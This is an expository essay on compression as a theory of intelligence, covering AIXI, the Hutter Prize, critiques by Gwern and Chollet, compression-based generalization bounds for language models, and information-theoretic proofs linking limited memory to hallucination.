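Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts, called AIXI, in 2000. With Shane Legg, Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI receives observations and rewards and follows the plan

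$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(\pi, q)$$

where $q$ runs over all programs that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far, and $R(\pi, q)$ is the total reward that plan $\pi$ would earn by some fixed time if $q$ were the real environment. In words, AIXI considers every possible world that fits the evidence, counts the simple ones more heavily, and picks the plan with the best average result.

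Hutter lists two key ingredients of intelligence, compression and utility maximization. Compression supplies the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ in his formula, which also contains rewards and a search over plans. The rules of chess fit into a short program, but an agent that knows them perfectly still has to search for a good move. Mahoney therefore goes too far in summarizing Hutter's work as showing that finding a rational agent's optimal behaviour is equivalent to compressing its observations. Bowery (2006) quotes this summary in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*.

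The choice of reference language also matters more for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor with a badly chosen language recovers as more data arrive, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent may never recover. They constructed a language that gives most of the weight to worlds in which any departure from one fixed plan leads to zero reward forever. As long as the plan earns some reward, AIXI follows it, and so never makes the observation that would correct its false belief about departing from the plan.

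### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Hutter offered prize money to test the idea on a real file. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* says the aim is to encourage intelligent compressors as a path to artificial general intelligence. The first contest used 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. Since 2020 the task has been to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia download from March 2006. About 75% of the file is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and formatting code.

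The contest's questions and answers illustrate why understanding should help compression, using a passage about HTML and XML, two languages for marking up documents, with twelve words removed. Matching letter patterns is enough to guess a few of the words, but supplying "two" before "types" requires counting the types that follow, and supplying "attribute" requires some knowledge of markup languages. A reader who understands more can restore more of the missing words, so more can be deleted without loss.

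An entry's score in the Hutter Prize is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the software. If the decompressor's size were not counted, an entrant could submit a one-gigabyte decompressor that contains all of enwik9 and prints it from an empty archive. The compressor's size is also counted, so that entrants cannot prepare the archive by hand or on a supercomputer and submit a trivial program that outputs it.

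Programs must run on one processor core with less than 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. The time limit is 50 hours in the record table but 100 in the older questions and answers. Hutter wanted to reward ideas instead of spending, and to let people with ordinary computers compete. The first winner had to cycle 8 kilometres to a friend's house to test the code.

| Date | Program | Author | Total size in bytes |
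|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 (starting point) | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 |
| May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 |

An entry that improves the record by 1% earns 1% of €500,000, and smaller improvements earn nothing. The eight awards since 2006 add up to €37,895, but the total at the top of the prize's page, €29,945, leaves out the latest. The September 2024 record still stood in the prize's table in April 2026. Competition has picked up since then, and a post on the prize's forum, *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries. One newer entry, *cmix-obias*, has public code, but its page lists no total size or award.

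It is hard to tell whether the winners are getting smarter. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, points out that entries often exploit formatting and the conventions of Wikipedia, and that nobody knows how far they have learned syntax or meaning. The rules allow this tuning. The listed changes in *fx2-cmix* include some language processing, but also a new article order and a Wikipedia-specific transformation. The organisers expect that large gains will require programs that learn the rules of language from the data, and that such programs would also compress other text well. Testing on other text would check this directly, which is why *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) uses hidden data.

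Another complaint is that a lossless compressor wastes bits on typing errors and accidents of wording, which a human reader forgets. The Hutter Prize organizers reply that these accidents add about the same number of bits to every entry, so they do not affect the ranking. A program can also correct the errors first and store a list of them to restore the original text. The reply is sound for the ranking, but if most of the 110 megabytes consists of unpredictable detail, large differences in understanding may change the compressed size by only a percent or two, about as much as rearranging the articles does.

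### A contest too small for large models

The essayist Gwern makes a different criticism in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, arguing that counting model size toward the total is elegant but rules out the scale at which AI has advanced. If a model is one terabyte (8 trillion bits) larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it breaks even only after compressing 800 terabytes, and the prize uses one gigabyte.

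Llama 2 7B could not win the prize even with perfect prediction, because its weights alone are over 120 times the size of the record entry. Gwern concludes that after 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from giving other researchers a convenient test file.

A prequential code partly avoids the charge because it leaves out the trained weights. Mahoney's ranking, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, uses enwik9 without the prize's hardware limits. In March 2026, Bellard's nncp, which uses a prequential code, led the ranking at 107,261,318 bytes.

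*tufazip* (He, 2026) reduced the total to 105,388,353 bytes by using a pretrained model with 34 million parameters, compressed to 4.33 megabytes. The compressor copies the model's two layers into a twelve-layer network with 163 million parameters, which keeps training as it processes the file. Including the pretrained model reduces the total only if it saves more than 4.33 megabytes elsewhere.

This takes two Nvidia B200 chips about a week (Downing 2026, *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*), so tufazip was not eligible for the prize. By November 2026, about a dozen programs that combine several kinds of predictor had beaten tufazip. A program that learns during compression avoids having its weights counted in the compressed size, but it can use almost nothing learned from other text. Today's language models owe most of their ability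 to training on trillions of tokens of such text.

Gwern's remedy is to test models on text that does not yet exist. Entrants would submit frozen models, and the organisers would run them on fixed hardware to predict later changes to Wikipedia. Nobody could store the answers in advance, so the scoring would not need to penalise model size. Every entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and would score only for improving on them, so newcomers would not have to relearn what the champion can already predict.

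The proposal would suit large models much better, but it would measure something different. Solomonoff's theorem and the minimum description length principle both depend on counting the model's size, which Gwern's contest leaves out. A good score would show that a model predicts well, but not that it had found a short explanation. The objection is also more to the size of the contest than to its principle, since the weights of a model such as Olmo 3 7B are very small compared with its whole training corpus.

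### Joint compression and the world behind the text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to large neural networks in a 2023 talk called *An Observation on Generalization*. He wanted to explain why training on unlabelled data should help with a task that nobody specified in advance. Let $X$ be a large body of text and $Y$ the data for the task. A good compressor given both can use patterns from $X$ to compress $Y$ further. If $X$ and $Y$ compress to 100 and 10 megabytes separately but 104 together, the 6 megabytes saved measure what they have in common.

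In the ideal case, this saving follows from conditional Kolmogorov complexity. $K(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when it has $X$ as an input. No other method of using $X$ to compress $Y$ can beat it by more than the length of that method's own program, so it extracts essentially everything in $X$ that is useful for $Y$. Training algorithms cannot easily take a trillion tokens as a single input, but they do not have to, because up to a small term

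$$K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y \mid X)$$

Compressing $X$ and $Y$ together is therefore as good as compressing $Y$ with access to $X$. Sutskever then treats a large neural network as a practical stand-in for the ideal compressor, and training as a search through the programs that its weights can express.

The mathematics is standard, but the argument is weak where it substitutes a real compressor for the ideal one. For example, gzip looks for repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes, so joining two large files saves almost nothing, whatever they have in common. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' small networks gained no clear benefit from training on a mixture of text, images and sound. Larger networks may find more shared structure, but the theorem does not establish how much, because it describes a search that always succeeds.

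Sutskever also argued that predicting text, which he described as a "projection of the world", requires a grasp of what produced it. The best-known example is a detective story. To predict the name when the detective reveals the culprit, a reader has to keep track of clues, lies and motives. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) quotes Sutskever's description but regards compression as a consequence of understanding, not the same thing.

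The example is persuasive about what perfect prediction would take, but solving the case saves very few bits. With five suspects, a model that guesses at random needs 2.3 bits to encode the culprit's name, and a model that is 95% sure of the right one needs 0.07. The saving is about 2.25 bits, out of roughly 400,000 for a novel of 600,000 characters at the rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia. A model could therefore compress detective stories very well without ever solving one. Supporters of Sutskever's argument can reply that reasoning about motives, unlike memorizing one culprit, also helps with millions of other passages. That is a good reason to expect some reasoning from a large enough model, but it doesn't prove that any given model has learned it.

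Good compression also doesn't have to reveal what Sutskever called "all the hidden secrets" in the data. An enciphered document has a short description, consisting of the plain text and the key, but finding it may take more training than is feasible. The Hutter Prize offers a more extreme case. If the universe follows simple laws from a simple beginning, a program that simulated all of it and located enwik9 inside might be only a few kilobytes long. That program would compress the Wikipedia text extremely well, but it would be useless to anyone who needed an answer before the simulation finished.

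Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that large models hold far more knowledge than any person does, in perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain has. He argues that to fit this knowledge in, they must find what different subjects have in common. His example is the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 answered that both involve a chain reaction, on very different scales of time and energy. Storing the idea of a chain reaction once, along with how each case differs, takes less room than storing two separate accounts.

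The shortage of space is real, but a model can also deal with it by forgetting. If compost heaps appear in few documents, forgetting them may be a better use of limited space than relating them to nuclear physics. Hinton's argument therefore gives models a reason to find analogies that take little space to store and are useful across a lot of text, but it doesn't imply that they find every one. GPT-4's answer suggests that it found this analogy itself, but chain reactions are a common topic, and the training text may already have contained the comparison.

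### Compressing the known and adapting to the new

François Chollet rejects the idea that compression amounts to intelligence. He created the ARC puzzles, which test whether a person or program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills. On this view, compression is a tool that an intelligent system applies to its past experience. The shortest description of that experience leaves out whatever it didn't require, including information that could be needed in a new situation. A courier who always takes the same route could reduce a city map to a list of turns, but would need the full map if a bridge closed.

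One reply is that a lossless compressor never discards the map, which is true of the encoded file but not of a language model's weights.

Prequential coding offers a stronger reply. If two networks end up predicting equally well, but one needed a million words and the other ten thousand, the faster learner produces the shorter file because it uses fewer bits on the early passages. Judging by file size therefore rewards something close to Chollet's efficiency, and a program that only memorizes does badly, since the next passage is usually new. The Hutter Prize's organisers go further and claim that sequential compression covers continual learning, learning from few examples and adaptation to new domains. Some researchers have solved ARC puzzles using compression as the guiding principle.

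How much this reply establishes depends on how new the next passage is. In enwik9, the next passage is more text from Wikipedia. If the data kept switching to unfamiliar tasks, a short total compressed length would be evidence of adaptability. But a compressor doesn't choose what data it gets next, whereas a person learning an unfamiliar game tries moves to find out what they do.

Chollet also wants to discount whatever the designers built in, so that a system gets no credit for its programmers' insight. The prize does penalize built-in knowledge, because the program's size counts toward the total. But a hundred kilobytes of hand-written rules about Wikipedia add less than 0.1% to a total of 110 megabytes, and they improve the score if they shrink the compressed text by even slightly more than that.

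## Compression as a theory of why models generalize

A language model generalizes if it predicts new text about as well as it predicts its training text. Solomonoff's theorem explains how short programs lead to good predictions, but only for a method that nobody can run. A more modest result from statistical learning theory applies to real models. A model that fits its training data well and has a short description will probably also predict new data from the same source well.

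### Why a short description should predict new data

A model can fit its training data by luck. One person is unlikely to call ten coin tosses in a row correctly by chance, but if 1,000 people try, at least one probably will. Training carries the same risk because it picks one model out of a huge number of candidates. At most $2^L$ models can have descriptions of $L$ bits or fewer, so if a model with a short description fits a lot of data, it is unlikely to have done so by luck.

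To make this precise, we fix a code for models before looking at the data. For any single model, the probability that its average loss on $n$ independent examples falls more than $\varepsilon$ below its true average is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst possible loss. We then allow a model with an $L$-bit codeword a failure probability of $\delta \cdot 2^{-L}$. Because no codeword may begin another, the terms $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1, so the chance that any model at all fails is at most $\delta$. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the Occam bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

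$$R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{train}} \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + L\ln 2}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is the model's true average loss, $R_{\text{train}}$ is its average loss on the training data, and $L$ is its description length in bits. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models.

Suppose a model with a 100,000-bit description, about 12 kilobytes, gets 50% of its predictions wrong on a million training documents. The square-root term in the bound is 0.19, so with 99% confidence the model's error rate on new documents is at most 69%. If the description were 3 million bits, that term would exceed 1 and the bound would allow any error rate. Researchers call a bound vacuous when the error rate it guarantees is no lower than that of random guessing.

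Testing a model on text held back from training gives a more accurate measure of how well it generalizes than any of these bounds. The bounds are interesting because they are based on the length of the model's description, so they show how much of its generalization could be due to simplicity.

### How a huge network can have a short description

Before training, a network of any size can be described very briefly, by its architecture and the seed of the random number generator that set its weights. Only what training adds needs further bits. A trained network may therefore have a much shorter description than its stored weights. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, takes up about 2 billion bits when stored at 16 bits per parameter, but describing it this way could take far fewer.

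One way to keep that addition small is to restrict training. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random recipe expanded into changes to the network's weights. Anyone with the list and the random seed can rebuild the model. A simpler method, quantization, rounds each weight of a finished model to between 2 and 4 bits, but the total number of bits still grows with the number of parameters, even if the model has learned very little.

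A third option is to describe the training run. The prequential code does this without counting any weights, but it has to reproduce the exact wording of every training document. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a "student" model on text that the student generates itself. At each step the student produces a numbered series of random samples, and a "teacher" model trained on real text picks one so that the picks follow the teacher's probabilities. The student then trains on that sample. The receiver has the same student and random seed, so the message only has to contain the number of each chosen sample.

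The number of bits needed per step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. If heads has a probability of 60% under the teacher and 50% under the student, recording one particular toss takes 1 bit, but giving the student tosses that follow the teacher's probabilities takes only about 0.03 bits per toss in a large batch. With models of 100 million parameters, this method used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding, which produced a code longer than the uncompressed weights.

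At equal loss, larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones, although they had more parameters. Qiu and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra computation that larger models contribute to decoding. Finding the right samples would take far too long for anyone to send a model this way, but a bound requires only that a short code exists, and its length is easy to calculate. However, the code describes the student, which is only an approximate copy of the teacher.

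### Bounds for real language models

The Occam bound requires a finite maximum loss, but cross-entropy loss has none, because a token with probability zero takes infinitely many bits. Lotfi and colleagues solved this by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries and a 10% share of guessing, no token can take more than 19 bits. They applied the bound to a compressed GPT-2 small trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens, and got the first non-vacuous bounds for a language model. The upper bounds were 12.12 bits per token for the loss on new documents, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, and 96.41% for the error rate in predicting the next token.

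These guarantees are weak, and the heavy compression damaged the model, which often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network trained normally had a much lower loss on held-out text (4.35 bits per token, compared with 10.53 for the compressed model), but its bound was 70.76, too high to be useful. A short description is enough to guarantee generalization, but failing to find one does not show that a model will generalize badly.

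The earlier bounds were weak partly because they counted each document as a single example. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved a version that counts every token, even though neighbouring tokens depend on one another. With so many more examples, rounding the weights provided enough compression, and the bounds covered models that write good text.

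| Model | Description | Unit counted as an example | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Short list of trained numbers | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small | Rounded weights | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | Weights rounded to 2 bits | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | Weights rounded to 2 bits | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The bound for GPT-2 small also shows that the model has learned more than which words tend to follow one another. Tables of such statistics gave bounds no better than 10.5 bits, because longer word sequences require larger tables.

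Counting tokens changes what the bound covers. It now limits the average loss if someone drew a new next token for each context in the data used to compute it. This is still a meaningful test, since many contexts, such as the start of a sentence, allow many continuations. But bounds of this kind do not cover new contexts, so they do not apply to a model's answer when a user types a new question.

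Llama 2 70B has a looser bound than the 7B model, although it predicts better, because its rounded weights take about ten times as many bits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models of different sizes, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter, the training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and the paper's improved bound allows the true loss to be about 2.6 bits higher. The largest part of that gap depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model per training token, which stays the same as models grow if each parameter always takes 3 bits.

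The gap can shrink further only if the description grows more slowly than the model. Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in a model from how far its loss fell during training, and found that it grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. *Requential Coding* has since confirmed this trend with an actual code for the model, which the earlier estimate lacked. For a model with 247 million parameters that predicts single characters, the gap was guaranteed to be at most 0.38 bits per character. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a bound from the extra bits that a prequential code uses, on average, because the model is still learning.

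The requential bound also reflects the harm in repeating data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the growth in its description outweighed this, so the bound was tightest after about one pass. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound for several tasks at once that depends on the bits needed to encode all their models together, so it tightens when structure shared between the tasks shortens that code. This gives Sutskever's argument about joint compression a form that holds for real models, provided someone can construct the shorter code.

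All these bounds limit only the average loss on text from the same source as the training data, including any errors in that text, so they cannot show which facts a model has learned.

### Grammar first, then common facts, then rare ones

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, try to predict what a model of limited size will learn. They start from the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the shortest possible encoding of a text $X$ by any model whose own description takes at most $c$ bits:

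$$h_X(c) = \min_{M}\,\{-\log_2 P_M(X) \;:\; K(P_M) \le c\}$$

$P_M$ is the probability that model $M$ assigns, and $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. As $c$ grows, the model can hold more patterns and the encoded text gets shorter. Nobody can compute this function, but its shape suggests the order in which patterns are worth storing. Suppose a rule of grammar takes 1,000 bits to state and saves 2 bits in each of a million sentences. Storing it saves 2,000 times its own length. A person's birthplace might take 10 bits to state and save 10 bits at each mention, so storing it saves 500 times its own length if the text mentions it 500 times, but only its own length if the text mentions it once. Eventually, extra bits in the model store only accidents of wording, and each one shortens the encoded text by at most one bit.

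Pan and colleagues turn this into quantitative predictions by describing an artificial source of text with two parts. The syntax part has a fixed size, while the knowledge part grows as the source produces more text. Each new sentence draws on either a new cluster of facts or one that earlier sentences used, with popular clusters more likely to be reused. This produces a long tail, in which the $i$-th most common cluster has a frequency proportional to $i^{-1/a}$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1.

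For an ideal learner that has seen $N$ sentences, the average loss per sentence above the unavoidable minimum is at most about

$$\frac{A}{N^{1-a}} + \frac{B}{N}$$

where $A$ depends on the knowledge part and $B$ on the syntax part, leaving out logarithmic factors. With $a = 2/3$, a thousand times more text makes the syntax term a thousand times smaller but the knowledge term only ten times smaller. The learner therefore masters grammar early, and rare facts account for most of the remaining loss.

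A second result is that, with plenty of data but room for only $C$ bits, the best model has an excess loss proportional to $C^{1-1/a}$. With $a = 2/3$, a hundred times more capacity reduces the excess loss to a tenth. This has the same form as the scaling laws that researchers have measured since 2020, in which loss falls as a power of model size. The best model stores only facts above a certain frequency and leaves out rarer ones, even if the training text repeats them many times.

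Pan and colleagues tested this on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Loss fell first on the most common facts and later on rarer ones, both as models grew and as training continued. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave false answers about facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, however long it trained. When every person appeared equally often, loss no longer followed a power law in model size. It stayed nearly flat up to a critical size and then dropped sharply. This supports the claim that scaling laws come from the uneven frequencies of facts in the text.

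The tests on real text are less conclusive. Models trained on FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, followed power laws, and smaller models failed on questions about obscure subjects in PopQA, a set of factual questions. But Pan and colleagues used the scaling curves to estimate how unevenly facts occur in FineWeb-edu. A stricter test would first count how often facts occur in the text, then use those counts to predict the curves.

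An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues supports the idea that regularities outlast isolated details. They trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the regular ones. But Pan and colleagues' theory covers only grammar and separate facts, and they leave reasoning that combines facts for future work. The theory may explain why a model can name a country's capital but not a village's mayor, without explaining how the model solves a new problem.

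### Simple by whose measure?

The Occam bound holds for any code chosen before seeing the data. Larger models look more complex if we describe them by their rounded weights, but they look simpler than smaller models with the same loss if we describe them by their training runs, as Qiu and colleagues do. Both descriptions are valid, so whether larger models are simpler depends on the code.

The requential code also assumes that the sender and receiver already share the training algorithm, so a model counts as simple if the algorithm can reach it with little guidance. This tightens the bounds, but the resulting explanation is close to claiming that networks generalize because their training method suits the text, which leaves open why the method suits the text.

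Bounds computed after training also don't explain why training produces simple models, though they are good evidence that trained models are much simpler than their parameter counts suggest. Networks can fit random labels, and for any training set, some weights fit it perfectly but fail on everything else. Something steers training away from those weights. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows that a model contains little information but not why, since the loss curves could have had a different shape.

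### Information that a limited learner can use

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. The output of a pseudorandom generator has a short description, yet no efficient learner can find any pattern in it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore consider only programs that finish within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code for data $X$:

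$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of that program, $|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The other term measures what still looks random to that learner. Pseudorandom data has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum apparent randomness.

Cellular automata illustrate the difference. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that change at every step by a fixed rule based only on a cell and its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, whose patterns repeat, and made no progress on rule 30, which is chaotic. On rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving with more compute. All three rules have equally short descriptions,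 but the models had much to learn only from rule 54.

The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but predicting the moves from the position requires inferring how the game went. Given enough compute, models trained with the position first had a higher loss but extracted more structure. They also report that reordering data can improve performance on unfamiliar tasks while making the training loss worse. So a lower loss does not always mean that a model has learned more, at least when the form of the data differs.

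When Qiu and colleagues compared datasets of 5 billion tokens each, models extracted the most structure from text, less from images, and very little from random or endlessly repeating strings. This may help explain why training on text produces such versatile models. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures only how much structure a model has extracted, not whether any of it is useful for a particular task.

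## Proofs that limited memory produces false answers

One of Pan and colleagues' small models gave false answers even about people who had appeared hundreds of times in its training text. Researchers call a fluent, confident, false statement a hallucination. Limited memory could plausibly cause such errors, but a model that has lost a fact could also answer "I don't know." An explanation based on memory therefore has to cover both why the model lost the fact and why it gave a false answer.

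### The fewest bits for a given error rate

Shannon's theory of lossy compression has a counterpart to entropy called the rate-distortion function. It gives the fewest bits per item that keep the average error at or below a chosen level. For facts with $K$ equally likely answers, where no fact gives a clue to another, the function is

$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - D\log_2(K-1) - h_2(D)$$

Here $D$ is the share of wrong answers, which ranges from 0 to $1 - 1/K$ (the share from blind guessing), and $h_2(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$.

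The formula comes from counting. There are $K^M$ possible lists of answers to $M$ questions. A memory of $B$ bits has $2^B$ possible states, and each state produces one list. If a fraction $D$ of the answers may be wrong, one list is acceptable for every true list that differs from it in at most $DM$ places. There are about $2^{M h_2(D)}$ ways to choose those places and $(K-1)^{DM}$ ways to fill them. The memory must have enough states to cover all $K^M$ lists. Taking logarithms and dividing by $M$ gives $R_K(D)$.

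With 10 possible answers per fact, perfect recall takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per fact. With 1 bit per fact, the lowest possible error rate is about 42%. Simple schemes do much worse. Recording only whether each answer is in the lower or upper half of the 10 possible answers leaves 80% wrong, while storing 30% of the facts exactly and guessing the rest leaves 63% wrong. The best codes describe many facts jointly by picking an answer list that matches the truth in most places from a prepared set of lists. Every answer has about a 58% chance of being right.

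Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, use this function to separate errors on facts a model never saw from errors on facts it stored too coarsely. There are $N$ possible questions with random answers, so only memory helps. The model sees the answers to $M$ of them and keeps at most $B$ bits. If $\delta^*(r)$ is the lowest error rate possible with $r$ bits per fact, the expected number of wrong answers to all $N$ questions is at least

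$$M\,\delta^*\!\left(\frac{B}{M}\right) + (N-M)\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The first term follows because the memory holds at most $B$ bits of information about the $M$ answers, and no method of reading it can add more. The second term counts the wrong guesses on unseen questions. Wang and colleagues work out a case with 5,000 questions, 10 possible answers and 160 bits of memory, enough to store 48 answers exactly.

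| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on seen facts | Lowest error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

In the last row, the model has seen every fact and still gets 83% wrong. If it stored 48 answers exactly and guessed the rest, it would get 89% wrong, so a memory that minimizes average error stores a little information about every fact and does not store any of them reliably. Training on more facts does not worsen the overall score here, even though it makes the model's answer about each seen fact less reliable.

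### Teaching models random facts

To look for this pattern in real models, Wang and colleagues invented names, gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained models on the pairs. They trained only an adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. The error rates below are for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on facts it had seen in training. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

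| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rise with the number of facts, and larger adapters delay the rise. At rank 16 and 8,192 facts, Qwen3-32B had an error rate of 29%, slightly better than the 8B model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its network for each token, did slightly worse than the 8B model, with 43%. On names the models had never seen, the error rate stayed near 90%.

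The trend matches the theorem's prediction, but it doesn't show that the adapters ran out of space. Wang and colleagues call rank only a proxy for memory, because the choice of layers, the training procedure and the architecture also affect how much an adapter can use. The gap between rank and usable memory looks large. Based on Qwen3-8B's published dimensions, the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights, while all 28,672 answers together come to about 95,000 bits, or one bit for every 33 weights. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, so the models may have been limited by too little training rather than too little memory.

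Two further results complicate the storage explanation. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 33% of 8,192 facts wrong when asked directly and 57% wrong when the questions were reworded, so some errors were failures to retrieve a stored fact. In another test, ten questions shared each underlying fact, which should reduce the load on memory tenfold. Sharing lowered the error rate at 28,672 questions from 87% to 56%. But those questions rested on only 2,868 independent facts, and the models had got only 8% wrong when taught 2,048 separate facts. The number of questions evidently mattered as well as the number of independent facts.

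### Why lost memory becomes a false claim

The theorem cannot explain why models make false claims instead of leaving questions unanswered, because it requires an answer to every question. A model allowed to decline could store 48 answers and never be wrong. But it would also need a record of which 48 questions it could answer, and the theorem does not count the memory for that record. By Wang and colleagues' formula, identifying 48 of the 5,000 questions would take about 387 bits, more than twice as much as the answers.

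*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats factual knowledge as a membership test. Out of a huge number of plausible claims, a small random set is true, and the model must judge whether a given claim belongs to that set. All the true claims appear in training, and the model may reject everything else, so it never has to guess about facts missing from its training data.

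Suppose the model accepts every true claim and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the false ones. A given memory state accepts about that fraction of all claims, so the chance that $n$ random facts all fall among them is about $\varepsilon^n$. Covering every possible set of facts therefore takes at least $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ states, or

$$\log_2(1/\varepsilon) \text{ bits per fact}$$

A false-positive rate of 1% requires at least 6.6 bits of memory per fact, and each halving of that rate requires one more bit. Computer scientists have known this limit since 1978 from work on Bloom filters, compact data structures that test whether an item is on a list and sometimes wrongly accept one that is not.

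A model that accepts only 1% of false claims can still accept many of them. Each person's birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the model would accept between three and four wrong dates per person on average. Reducing this to one takes about 8.5 bits per person, as much as storing the date itself.

Guo and Li's theorem also covers models that forget some facts or give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If $\mu_K$ is the distribution of scores on true claims and $\mu_N$ the distribution on false ones, then the minimum memory per fact, when true claims are rare, is

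$$\min\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

over all pairs of distributions that meet the chosen limits on error. If true and false claims get the same scores, the divergence is zero and the model needs no memory. At a false-positive rate of 1%, permission to reject 10% of the true claims lowers the cost from 6.6 to 5.5 bits per fact. Accepting no false claims at all costs an unlimited amount, even for a model that may forget most of what it learned.

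That last result depends on letting the number of plausible claims grow without limit, but the memory needed to store a fact exactly grows only with the logarithm of that number. With a billion false claims for every true one, each fact takes roughly 30 bits. A model with 6.6 bits per fact could therefore keep about a fifth of the facts, reject everything else and never accept a false claim. Whether a model with limited memory leaves gaps like this or accepts false claims depends on how training penalizes each kind of error.

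Log loss is closely related to the loss used in pretraining. If $x$ is the model's confidence in a claim, the loss is $-\ln x$ for a true claim and $-\ln(1-x)$ for a false one, so zero confidence in a true claim gives infinite loss. Guo and Li proved that, under log loss, the best use of limited memory is to give all true claims one shared score, give a fraction $q$ of the false claims the same score, and give the rest zero. This takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact. With 2 bits per fact, a quarter of the false claims get the same score as the facts. Separating claims within this group would also take memory, and no threshold on the score can reject its false claims without rejecting the facts too.

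The theorem makes the two scores equal, but how high they are depends on how training weights the errors. If true and false claims each contribute half the loss, the shared score in the 2-bit example is 80%. If each false claim counted as much as each true one, the score would be about 1%, too low to count as confident, because there are 364 false dates for every true one. The theorem therefore explains confident falsehoods only if training gives facts much more weight than their small share of all possible claims.

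Guo and Li tested the predicted scores on small networks, with up to 33,085 parameters, that learned to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings. Training used equal numbers of true and false strings. Some false strings received the same high scores as the true ones, and the networks accepted more false strings when the true strings were given more weight. The divergence between the scores of true and false strings was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same losses. When the true strings had little weight, both sets of scores spread out more than the theory predicts.

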